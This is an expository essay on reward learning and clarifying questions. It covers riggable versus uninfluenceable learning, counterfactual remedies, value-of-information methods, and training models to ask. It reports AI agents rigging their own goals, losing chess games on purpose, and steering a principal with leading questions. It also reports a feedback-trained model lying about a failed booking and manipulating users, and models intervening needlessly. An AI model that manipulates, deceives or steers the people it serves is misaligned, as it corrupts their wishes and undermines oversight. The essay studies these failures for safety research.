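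Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent's beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, always equal its prior. But an unriggable process is not always uninfluenceable. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested describing the difference in terms of treatment effects. The agent's choice has no effect on the goal in any individual case if the process is uninfluenceable, whereas the effects under an unriggable process may be large but average out to zero, like those of a drug that helps as many patients as it harms.

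### One child and three pairs of parents

Armstrong and colleagues apply the definitions to a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent. Either parent gives a definite answer, and the child accepts it as final. The two possible reward functions are Banker and Doctor. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child scores 10 if the goal turns out to be Banker and 1 if it is Doctor. With the same learning rule, the process can be uninfluenceable, unriggable but still influenceable, or riggable, depending only on the prior over what the parents would say.

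Suppose first that both parents would give the same answer, which is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor". Banker is then the right goal in one world and Doctor in the other, and asking either parent reveals which world the child is in, so the process is uninfluenceable. The child's expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 whichever parent it asks, so it has no reason to favour one.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say Banker or Doctor, independently of the other. There are then four possible worlds, each with a probability of one quarter. Asking either parent gives an even chance of Banker and Doctor, so the average goal is the same whichever parent the agent asks, and the process is unriggable.

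But the child's learning process is not uninfluenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain that Banker is the right goal, although it can't tell whether the father would have agreed. That certainty is justified only if Banker is the right goal even in the world where he disagrees. If the child asks the father instead, the same reasoning makes Doctor the right goal in that world. No rule can assign both goals to one world with certainty, so the child isn't learning a fact about its environment. Whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides its career, even though it can't predict which career that will be.

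Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her yields Banker and 10 points, and asking him yields Doctor and 1 point. The process is riggable because the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

When the parents are independent, the child is unable to rig its goal only while it thinks the mother alone is as likely to favour banking as the father alone. The chance of hearing "banker" from the mother is the chance that both parents favour banking plus the chance that only she does. For the father, it is the chance that both do plus the chance that only he does. As *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out, almost any new information makes these chances unequal. An agent that can't rig its goal at first may therefore become able to just by getting to know people better. For example, if the child finds the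 mother's diary and learns that she favours banking, asking her is worth 10, while asking the father is still worth only 5.5.

### Playing to lose

An unriggable process can go badly wrong even without a diary. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The reward function White gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise, and Black gives 1 minus White's reward. Normally the agent plays white with the goal White after heads, and black with the goal Black after tails. But before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals without swapping sides.

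The agent has an even chance of ending up with White whether or not it swaps the goals, because after a swap tails leads to White and heads to Black. The average goal is the same either way, so the process is unriggable. But after swapping, the agent scores a point whenever its own side fails to win, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Against an equal opponent, with no draws, swapping raises its expected score from 0.5 to nearly 1. The agent therefore swaps the goals and tries to lose every game, although its designers wanted it to try to win.

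The first of the paper's two main theorems says that unriggable processes are nearly uninfluenceable. For any unriggable process, there is a set of environments, a prior over them and an uninfluenceable process that gives the same average reward function after every history, while the agent's observations keep the same probabilities. Since V depends only on the average reward function, the two processes lead to the same best behaviour.

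*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the theorem with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. The ghost waits until the child has chosen a parent, then possesses that parent and gives its own answer. The child sees no difference, since each parent still says "banker" half the time. But the ghost's opinion now determines the answer whichever parent the child chooses, so the process is uninfluenceable. The process is also stable, because finding the ghost's diary changes the child's expectations about both parents equally.

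The same trick works for chess. Suppose a ghost decides in advance whether the goal will be White or Black, and controls the coin so that the result always leads to that goal, whether or not the agent has swapped. The agent now can't affect the goal, but it can still choose which side to play, and it chooses the side it wants to lose. The agent therefore still loses its games on purpose, even though the process is uninfluenceable.

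The theorem is therefore less reassuring than it seems. It shows that an unriggable agent behaves as if it were learning honestly about some set of worlds, but these may be worlds that nobody believes in. Armstrong and colleagues also give a version for the child that needs no ghost and keeps the original four worlds, but its goals are peculiar. When both parents favour banking, the right reward function is 1.5 × Banker − 0.5 × Doctor, which counts success as a doctor against the child. When they disagree, it is 0.5 × Banker + 0.5 × Doctor. A child who hears "banker" from its mother thinks these two cases equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is Banker, as required.

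### Giving up reward for certain

The other main theorem concerns riggable processes. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the agent might learn. An agent that follows such a policy gets less reward than it could have, whatever its true goal is.

That can happen in the earlier example, where the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", if we add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. Under the Banker reward function, asking the mother gives 9 and asking the father gives 10. Under Doctor, asking the mother gives 0 and asking the father gives 1. Asking the father is better by 1 under both. But the child scores each choice by the goal it would have afterwards, so it compares 9 under Banker for asking the mother with 1 under Doctor for asking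 the father, and asks the mother. It would do so at any penalty below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty, and that every riggable process can be relabelled into one that makes an agent do so. Relabelling keeps the learning rule but changes what its goals reward. For example, the child's questions and the parents' answers could stay the same while the pay for the two careers changes.

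The proof constructs the bad case from two actions, *a* and *b*, that lead to different average goals at some point in the process. Any riggable process must have such a point. The proof relabels the goals so that every one of them scores *b* exactly one point above *a*. It also sets the scores so that the average goal the agent gets from doing *a* scores *a* at 1 and *b* at 2, while the average goal it gets from doing *b* scores *a* at −1 and *b* at 0. The agent expects 1 from *a* and 0 from *b*, so it does *a*, although *b* is better by every goal it could have.

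The theorem shows that the flaw lies in the learning process, though a particular riggable agent may not behave this way, because its actual goals may not combine in the way that leads to the sacrifice. If the learning rule is unriggable, designers can rule out the sacrifice by examining the rule alone. If it is riggable, they would have to check every combination of goals that the agent might learn.

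### A robot that asks too much or too little

Armstrong and colleagues also ran the parent example as a simulation. A robot starts on a small grid with money one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. The money is worth 10 if the goal is Banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 if the goal is Doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the robot reaches tells it which goal is right. If it asks nobody, it stays at half Banker and half Doctor.

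Armstrong and colleagues trained two agents with Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error how much each move is worth, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup. The standard agent takes the first answer it gets as its goal. The counterfactual agent serves whatever goal it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, whether or not it goes there. They treat the mother's answer as correct and score both agents by it.

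| What the parents would say | Standard agent's plan | Score by the goal it ends up with | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
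| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning rule gives it the Banker goal only if she actually says it. So the agent walks two steps east, hears the expected answer, walks back and takes the money, losing 0.4 in reward on the trip.

In the second row, the robot knows that either parent would send it for the stethoscope, which is worth only 1. As long as it asks neither, half of its goal is still Banker, so taking the money scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by that mixed goal. By the correct goal, taking the money scores −0.1, the penalty for the step. The robot avoids asking because it knows the answer and would score lower if it had to act on it.

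When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It averages 5.2 when the mother would have agreed, but when she would have disagreed it fetches the wrong thing and scores −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

Armstrong and colleagues chose the mother as the authority and built the counterfactual agent around her, so its good scores are unsurprising. The standard agent's plans matter more, because they show that a simple learning algorithm finds these failures without being directed to them. The grid is tiny and the robot's prior already includes what each parent might say, so the runs can't be used to estimate how often a more complicated system would do the same.

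One can also debate whether the trip in the first row is a failure. It wastes time in the example because the robot can't be wrong about the mother. A real agent can be wrong about what its principal will say, so asking even when it thinks it knows the answer lets the principal give one it didn't expect. The counterfactual agent takes the money without speaking to anyone. If Cora did the same, she would start work based on her own prediction of what Prince wants, which is a worse habit for a corrigible agent than asking an unnecessary question.

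### Two questions for Prince

Suppose Cora can ask Prince "Which rooms feel cluttered?" or "Which walls are you tired of?", and uses his reply to decide whether the job is tidying or painting. If he has hated the clutter for months and would say so whichever she asked, her process is uninfluenceable. If the two replies are equally likely whichever she asks, but he might answer the two questions differently, the process is unriggable, but only until she knows him better. If the clutter question is more likely than the wall question to get the reply "tidy", the process is riggable.

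To put invented numbers on the last case, suppose Cora can score 10 at tidying if tidying is the goal, but only 4 at painting if painting is the goal, because she paints badly. The clutter question gets the answer "tidy" 80% of the time, and the wall question gets it 40% of the time. Asking about clutter gives an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and asking about walls gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. If Cora maximized V, she would ask about clutter, even if doing so lowered her score by up to 2.4 points on whichever job she then did. She wouldn't need to lie, and her question would sound ordinary to Prince.

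Harms's Cora isn't supposed to maximize anything of this kind. But whether a learning process is riggable doesn't depend on what the agent does with it. "Ask Prince and do what he says" is riggable even if the agent never exploits it, and in that case only the agent's character protects Prince.

Being free to choose her words makes Cora's position worse. *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. ("Wireheading" means getting reward by interfering with its source.) If the bot can only send a fixed message asking for the password, it learns whether each user knows it. If it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling everyone the password and then admitting them. The question "I take it you want the place tidied, shall I begin?" works in much the same way, because it supplies its own answer.

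Cora could allow for the effect of her question instead of taking replies at face value. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Prince really wants tidying or painting. Asked about clutter, a Prince who wants tidying says "tidy" 95% of the time, and a Prince who wants painting says it 65% of the time. That gives the same 80% overall. But "tidy" is now weak evidence, so hearing it raises her probability that he wants tidying only from 50% to 59%. Hearing "paint", which is more surprising, lowers it to 12.5%. Averaged over the two replies, 0.8 × 0.594 + 0.2 × 0.125, her probability is still 50%. She can no longer expect any question to shift her goal towards tidying, although she will learn more from some questions than from others.

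*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this approach direct learning. The agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and people's replies as evidence about it. Under certain assumptions, its only reason to affect those replies is to make them more informative. The difficulty is that Cora can't learn the 95% and 65% figures from experience, because nobody observes what Prince wants independently of what he says and does. Her designers have to supply them. If they treat a leading question as a neutral one, she will draw the wrong conclusion from his reply and have no way to notice. She can then also steer him by accident, because the definitions use the agent's own prior and so limit only the steering she can foresee.

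Direct learning also requires that Prince really want something before Cora asks. Readers of an earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, disagreed about whether people have such preferences. One argued that a wish to have a nice time now probably exists from the start, but that preferences about the distant future aren't detailed enough to act on until people reflect on them. Another replied that such values are already implicit in how a person's brain works, since something must produce the eventual answer. Prince's taste in halls falls somewhere between these examples. Suppose he decides that he likes "calm" rooms only because Cora asked him to choose between warm and calm. His brain was already disposed to give that answer to that question, but it was also disposed to give other answers to other questions. Cora's choice of question then determines which disposition counts, just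 as her choice of which parent to ask determines the answer when the two parents disagree.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximize whatever reward function somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal, because it can't change the past. If they tell it to maximize whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write a convenient goal and put that in. The designers can fix this by telling it to maximize whatever the envelope would have contained an hour from now if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it gains nothing, because that note is no evidence of what somebody else would have written in its absence.

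In general, designers pick a default policy π₀ and define the right goal in each environment by

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

For each possible world, the new learning process works out which histories would have followed if the agent had used the default policy, π₀, and applies the old learning process to them. The result depends on the world and on a policy that the designers fixed beforehand, so the agent's actual actions don't affect it. In the envelope example, π₀ is the null policy, which does nothing.

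*Learning and manipulating learning* shows how the counterfactual version could fix a learning process that an AI can rig. In its example, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It can consult two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It plans to investigate until it is sure which guard is truthful, then ask that guard and believe the answer. Suppose it becomes nearly sure that the red guard is truthful, expects to hear "cake", and finds death easier to supply. Because it hasn't asked yet, it still has time to rig the result. It can stop investigating just short of certainty, so that the rule about believing the answer never applies, or it can take control of the guard and force him to say "death". An AI that asks a guard at random and takes the reply as its goal may end up with the wrong goal, but it can't choose which goal it gets. The counterfactual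 version prevents the rigging and still uses the truthful guard, because the AI aims for what that guard would have said if it had asked at once.

Everitt and colleagues show that a counterfactual agent's only remaining reason to affect its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the one it would have had under the default policy. Designers also don't have to specify how a hidden preference turns into replies, as they do for direct learning. The agent only has to predict how people would have responded, and it can learn that from experience as long as people respond the same way in the actual and counterfactual situations.

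Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic repair, which changes the learned goals just enough to keep their average fixed. This makes the learning process unriggable, but it can produce odd goals. Suppose Cora's default is to tidy without asking, and that if she does ask, Prince is equally likely to say "tidy" or "paint". To keep the average at pure tidying, the repair turns "paint" into a goal of half tidying and half painting. It turns "tidy" into 1.5 × tidying − 0.5 × painting, so she would count a well-painted wall as a loss. Cora could no longer gain by steering Prince, but she wouldn't be doing quite what he asked, whichever answer he gave.

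### What designers must settle in advance

The counterfactual remedy works only as well as its default policy, and the mathematics doesn't determine which default to use. In the simulation, the mother's answer was correct because Armstrong and colleagues chose a default of walking to the mother. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent that asked him would have scored the maximum of 5.2. The null policy doesn't work for Cora, because if nobody had switched her on, Prince would never have told her to make the house look nice. A more useful default might be to ask him "What would you like me to do?" once and then wait. Cora would act on the reply he would have given to that question, so she would gain nothing by dwelling on the clutter. But the wording of the default question would also shape his answer, as any wording would. Her designers would have chosen the frame instead of her,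 which removes her incentive to steer Prince but still leaves him subject to an influence he didn't choose.

If the learning process is to ask a parent, the designers must also define "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues note that this could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a machine come to refer to things in the world. The definition matters because an agent could show the mother a glossy brochure from a bank before putting the question to her, and arguably it would still have asked her.

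Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent will also ignore a person's correction to its goal if the person would not have made that correction under the default policy. This is a serious defect in a corrigible agent. Suppose Cora clears Prince's desk and he tells her to leave it alone in future. Under the default policy, she would have asked her question and waited instead of clearing the desk, so he would have had no reason to object. If Cora served only her counterfactual goal, she would therefore have grounds to keep clearing his desk.

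An agent that uses either kind of uninfluenceable learning can still treat people roughly, because it still seeks information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates a user to learn more about the user's preferences. Cora's instruction not to pester Prince would have to be added separately.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the largest drawback of unriggability in their conclusion. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can usually affect what modifications they make. The designers of an unriggable process therefore have to work out a great deal rigorously before they switch it on. This conflicts with corrigibility, whose whole purpose is to let people fix what they failed to work out. Prince can't have complete freedom to redefine Cora's goal at any time and also a guarantee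 that she can't gain from how he uses it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify, and leave that to further research.

Everitt and colleagues sketch one compromise. The agent uses an uninfluenceable process and plans as if that process were permanent, even though people may replace it. It therefore sees no benefit in preventing or causing a replacement. If the counterfactual goal causes trouble, people can swap it for a simpler rule, such as obeying the latest instruction. This result assumes, among other things, that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption is strained for Cora, who narrates her reasoning as she works. Prince hears what she thinks her goal is and reacts to it, so the contents of her goal can change his behaviour directly.

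A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a more basic objection. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile. Its learning process is uninfluenceable, since nothing it does can change the goal, but it still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The definitions rule out manipulating people to change the goal, but not manipulating them to achieve it. If Cora knew for certain that her job was to make Prince pleased with his hall, she would have no reason to bias his answers, but changing his taste might well be easier than changing the hall. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* does not separately represent a person whose wishes change along the way, whereas *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reserves the word "uninfluenceable" for cases where those wishes would develop in the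 same way whatever the agent did.

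## How an agent chooses its questions, and when leading questions pay

An agent has to decide whether a question is worth asking before it chooses the wording. Designers often settle this by computing the value of information, a method from 1960s decision theory. The method assumes that an answer tells the agent about a wish the person already has. The calculation then counts against a leading question, because it is a bad way to learn what that wish is, but it can favour one if the answer creates the wish.

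### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a simple version for assistants that run on language models. The agent doesn't know the user's wish, θ, but it has a belief *b* that gives each possible wish a probability. Acting now is worth

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

where U(θ, a) is how well action *a* serves wish θ. In words, the agent works out the average result of each action and takes the best one. If it asks question *q* and hears answer *y*, its belief changes to *b*ᵧ. The value of the question is

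VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · V(bᵧ) − V(b)

which is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The agent subtracts a cost for bothering the user, asks the question that comes out highest, and acts without asking if none comes out above zero.

In the invented scores from the rigging example, tidying scores 10 if Prince wants it, repainting scores 4 if he wants that, and the wrong job scores 0. Cora thinks the two wishes are equally likely, so her expected score without asking is 5 for tidying and 2 for repainting. A plain question that gets a true answer lets her do the right job every time, for an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. That is 2 points more than tidying without asking, so she should ask if the burden on Prince is less than 2 points.

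Those 2 points are also her expected regret if she tidies without asking, because half the time she misses a painting job worth 4. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to study when people ask for clarification and when they act without it. On either measure, a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. If Cora would tidy today whatever Prince said about his curtains, she has no reason to ask about them, even if she is unsure what he thinks.

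Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In one comparison, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, so a good agent should ask more questions before it diagnoses. Their agent did at least as well as the best hand-tuned method in 18 of 20 conditions. Many of the hand-tuned methods ask questions until their confidence passes a threshold, which someone has to choose again for each task.

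The user can sometimes correct an agent after it acts, which makes asking less valuable. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, account for this in an assistant called REVOIR. To continue the illustration, suppose Prince loses 1 point by answering a question, and also by telling Cora that she has started on the wrong job. Asking is then worth 7 − 1 = 6. Starting to tidy and waiting for an objection is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 6.5, because only a Prince who wants paint has to speak up. In tests on ambiguous factual questions with one small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification overall once users could correct it.

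REVOIR also did well at planning meals in a simulated home, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In the tests on factual questions, the penalty for asking depended on how many words the user had to read and write. Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question. Neither penalty increases if a question changes what the user wants.

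### The leading question

Suppose Cora asks, "Shall I just give the place a good tidy?" and 80% of principals say yes. Of every ten principals, five already want tidying and five already want repainting. The five who want tidying say yes, and so do three of the others, perhaps because it feels awkward to object. The other two ask for paint. Cora still does best to follow the answer, since five of the eight who say yes do want tidying. She earns 10 points from each of those five, 4 from each of the two who ask for paint, and nothing from the three who say yes but want repainting. Her total is 58 points, or 5.8 per principal.

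The leading question is therefore worth only 0.8, compared with 2 for the plain one. If answering loses Prince 1 point, Cora would do better to tidy without asking it. The leading question could never be worth more than the plain one, because Cora could produce the same pattern of answers by asking plainly and, three times in five when she heard "paint", changing it to "tidy". That would throw away information, and throwing away information can't help her choose the right job.

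Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, before subtracting costs, asking never makes the best available action worse on average, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. They limit the proof to "questions that change only information" and leave the usefulness of each action as it was.

That limit does not apply to a question that creates a preference. Suppose that none of the ten principals has a view about the house until Cora asks, and that each then wants whatever he answers. A plain question gets each answer half the time and is still worth 7 points per person. After the leading question, eight people want tidying, two want repainting, and all of them get what they want. The total is now 88 points, or 8.8 per person. Cora applies the same formula to the same answers, but she now chooses the leading question.

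The clutter question in the earlier example of a riggable process also scored 8.8, but there Cora took replies at face value, and she could have fixed that by treating them as evidence. Here she reads the evidence correctly, because Prince really does want the house tidy by the time she starts work. Judging his answers better would therefore not remove her reason to lead him. The formula also rests on the assumption that his new preference counts for as much as one he already had.

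Real principals probably fall between these extremes. Three of the ten said "tidy" only because of the wording. If a fraction *k* of people like them come to want tidying, the leading question is worth 5.8 + 3*k* on average. This exceeds 7, making leading the better choice, when *k* is above 0.4. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that some people come to favour an answer they never meant to give, but they don't provide a value for *k*.

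An agent that can foresee such changes also has a reason to avoid some subjects. Suppose half of all principals would be happy with tidying if Cora didn't ask about the walls, but asking makes all principals want new paint. Asking then scores 4, while tidying without asking scores 5. The question has negative value, which the proof rules out for questions that only inform.

Dong's and Nguyen-Hien's assistants would not discover any of this. To value a question, each assistant assumes a user with a particular wish, predicts that user's answer, and scores the resulting action by the same wish. Because the wish never changes in this calculation, a leading question can only look like a noisy one. The agent therefore has no reason to lead the user on purpose, but it also can't tell whether a question gave Prince a new wish or uncovered an old one. Dong and colleagues also restrict their agent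 to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because it has to consider every possible answer, so the user picks from a list that the agent wrote.

Some agents try to reduce their uncertainty as much as possible, regardless of how useful the knowledge is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that, with one model, these agents needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR to reach similar accuracy. Such an agent would not particularly favor easy jobs. But if answers create wishes, Cora ends up certain of what Prince wants after either question, so an agent that cares only about certainty has no reason to prefer the plain question.

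An agent that learns from results doesn't have even the accidental protection of a model that assumes wishes stay fixed. If its reward is how pleased people are at the end, it can find the questions that score 8.8 by trial and error, even if nobody programmed it with the idea that preferences change.

### Teaching models to ask

Most methods for training language models to ask clarifying questions avoid that kind of reward. STaR-GATE, which Andukuri and colleagues published in 2024, uses three models. An oracle reads a task and a description of an invented user, then writes an ideal response. A role-player reads the same description and answers questions as that user would. The questioner sees only the task and has to find out the rest. Its reward is

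log P(ideal response | task, conversation)

or how likely the ideal response becomes, according to an untrained copy of the questioner, once that copy has seen the conversation. If the task is to suggest a pasta recipe and the invented user is vegetarian, a question about diet makes the oracle's recipe easier to predict. STaR-GATE trains the questioner to imitate its most successful conversations.

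Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, keep this reward but also learn from failures. Their questioner holds ten conversations for each task and user, and the training makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely. It trains the final response the same way, so that good questions don't end in a poor answer. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those of an untrained model in 83% of comparisons, compared with 74% for STaR-GATE.

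This reward gives the questioner no incentive to change the user, because the oracle writes its ideal response from the user's description alone, and questions can't alter that description. If a question led the role-player away from its description, the reward would usually fall. But a role-player that can see its description should be hard to influence. In that case "You'd like something vegetarian, wouldn't you?" works just as well as "Is there anything you don't eat?", and training doesn't favour the neutral wording. A questioner could therefore pick up a leading style that does damage only when it is used on real people.

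*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method that borrows from image generators, which learn to turn noise back into a picture. In the first stage, a large model takes a written profile of somebody's taste in films and writes questions that would reveal its contents. It then deletes the answers one by one, from the most specific to the most general, until nothing is left. In the second stage, a smaller model learns to reverse the process by looking at a partly empty profile and asking the question that would restore the next piece. It therefore learns to ask about genres before directors, and directors before special effects.

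This training rewards the questioner for reproducing the large model's questions. To test the questioner, Montazeralghaem and colleagues had it question a simulated user, then compared the profile it rebuilt with the original. The simulated user looks up each answer in the complete profile. If the profile has nothing on the subject, the answer is recorded as "No Preference". Training raised the score from 0.4 to 0.68 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

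A real person who has never thought about the tone of a film might form a preference while answering, as Prince did with "calm". The simulated user can't do this, so the tests leave out constructed preferences. The large model can also see the answers when it writes its questions. It might ask "Do you like action movies?" because the profile lists action. The simulated user says yes because the profile lists action, whereas a real user may say yes to a genre he would never have named.

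*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions without training a questioner. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about what an investor cares about. At each turn it favours the question expected to reveal the most about how the investor would rank the available portfolios. It can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, confirm a firm rule or explain their views in their own words.

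Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, each with a fixed, hidden utility function. They measured how far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best one by the investor's own standard. GUIDE's average shortfall after one exchange was 0.28, compared with 0.65 and 0.68 for two earlier methods. After five exchanges, GUIDE's shortfall fell to 0.04.

In its opening turns, GUIDE suggests considerations that might matter to the investor. One of the simulated investors secretly cares about sustainability, so suggesting it to him can only reveal a preference he already has. A real investor might begin to care about sustainability because GUIDE brought it up, and the shortfall would then depend on whether it was measured against his old preferences or his new ones. Tiwari and colleagues name tests with human subjects as a next step.

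All of these methods rely on simulated users whose profiles stay fixed, so their results can't show whether a question changed anyone's preferences. Better simulations might help, but they would have to react to wording as people do. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated users with human annotators, the two agreed on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This is some evidence that the simulated users judge answers realistically, but the comparison didn't test how questions affect them.

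Wording affects language models, though apparently not in the way it affects people. Survey researchers have long found that people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the same tendency and found that they lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In German and Polish, wording also mattered, but with no clear pattern. A designer who tested "Shall I just give the place a good tidy?" on simulated Princes might conclude from their answers that the question puts real people off tidying.

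### When models ask and when they guess

Models have to recognize which gaps in an instruction matter. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with problems that have exact solutions, such as scheduling a meeting or choosing a flat for a group. A model should act if some choice is right however the gap is filled. It should ask if the right choice depends on a missing preference or a missing rule for combining people's preferences. If no choice meets all the requirements, it should propose relaxing one.

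In one example, four residents must choose one of four flats. The rule is to pick the flat whose worst ranking by any resident is highest. One resident hasn't said whether he prefers the first flat or the third. The first flat wins either way, so his answer would have no value and the model should choose that flat without asking. In a second version of the problem, he hasn't said whether he prefers the first flat or the second. Whichever he prefers will win, so the model has to ask him.

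Half of the 4,320 problems called for action and half for a question or a relaxed requirement. The models made these errors:

| Model | Asked or relaxed when it should have acted | Wrong decision when it should have asked or relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 of 2,160 (14.0%) | 18 of 2,160 (0.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 468 of 2,160 (21.7%) | 83 of 2,160 (3.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 244 of 2,160 (11.3%) | 123 of 2,160 (5.7%) |

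All three models were much more likely to intervene needlessly than to fail to intervene when they should have. They improved when Li and colleagues specified exactly what a response had to contain, and improved again when the model also had to supply evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. On a subset of 2,160 problems, the two changes together raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 97.6% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 85.7% to 94.2%. Computing a question's value consists mostly of finding the best action for each possible answer, so models may ask needlessly partly because they skip this step.

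Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the opposite fault when they tested models on ambiguous factual questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions, and the more reasoning effort GPT-5.4-mini used, the fewer clarifications it asked for. It seemed to use the extra effort to refine an answer to the interpretation it had already picked. The tasks may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' problems make the missing information easy to spot and list asking among the permitted responses, which could encourage a model to treat every gap as a reason to ask. With an ambiguous factual question, a model can easily answer without noticing that there is a second interpretation.

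"Make the house look nice" is more like the vague factual question, so these results suggest that a model in Cora's place could well start work on its own interpretation without asking. But neither test included an instruction whose meaning the person hadn't yet decided. In Li and colleagues' problems, the only penalty for a needless question is a mark for the wrong decision. In Prince's house, the question could also start him thinking about his walls, even though Cora had calculated that his answer wouldn't help her.

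### What training on approval teaches

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the kind of reward that the clarification methods avoid. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated users rated a model's replies with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained the model towards the replies that users liked and away from the ones they disliked. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests before this training.

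One of their tasks produced questions that, out of context, look like clarifying questions. A user asks the model to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Users tend to give a thumbs down when the model admits the failure. After training, the model often claimed it had made the booking. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether he was sure he wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more information. The tool had already failed, so the user's answers could not help the model make the booking and the questions could only improve its rating.

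Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. On the booking task, this stopped the trained model from learning to lie. Instead, it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder for a filter to catch because a question that raises doubts contains no false statement. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour on another task, even when that data made up three-quarters of the total.

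A different task comes closer to the calculation that gave 8.8. The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. During training, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. It increased its reward by changing what users decided to do, and they were pleased with the result. These users were simulated, like the questioners' role-players, but Williams and colleagues let the conversation sway them.

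They describe this last set-up as unrealistic, and wrote the simulated users so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings. The experiments therefore don't show how often real users would reward steering. In a further test, though, only 2% of users were easy to win over with harmful advice. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect any change.

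A version of this problem appeared in a real product in 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also included other changes, so the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

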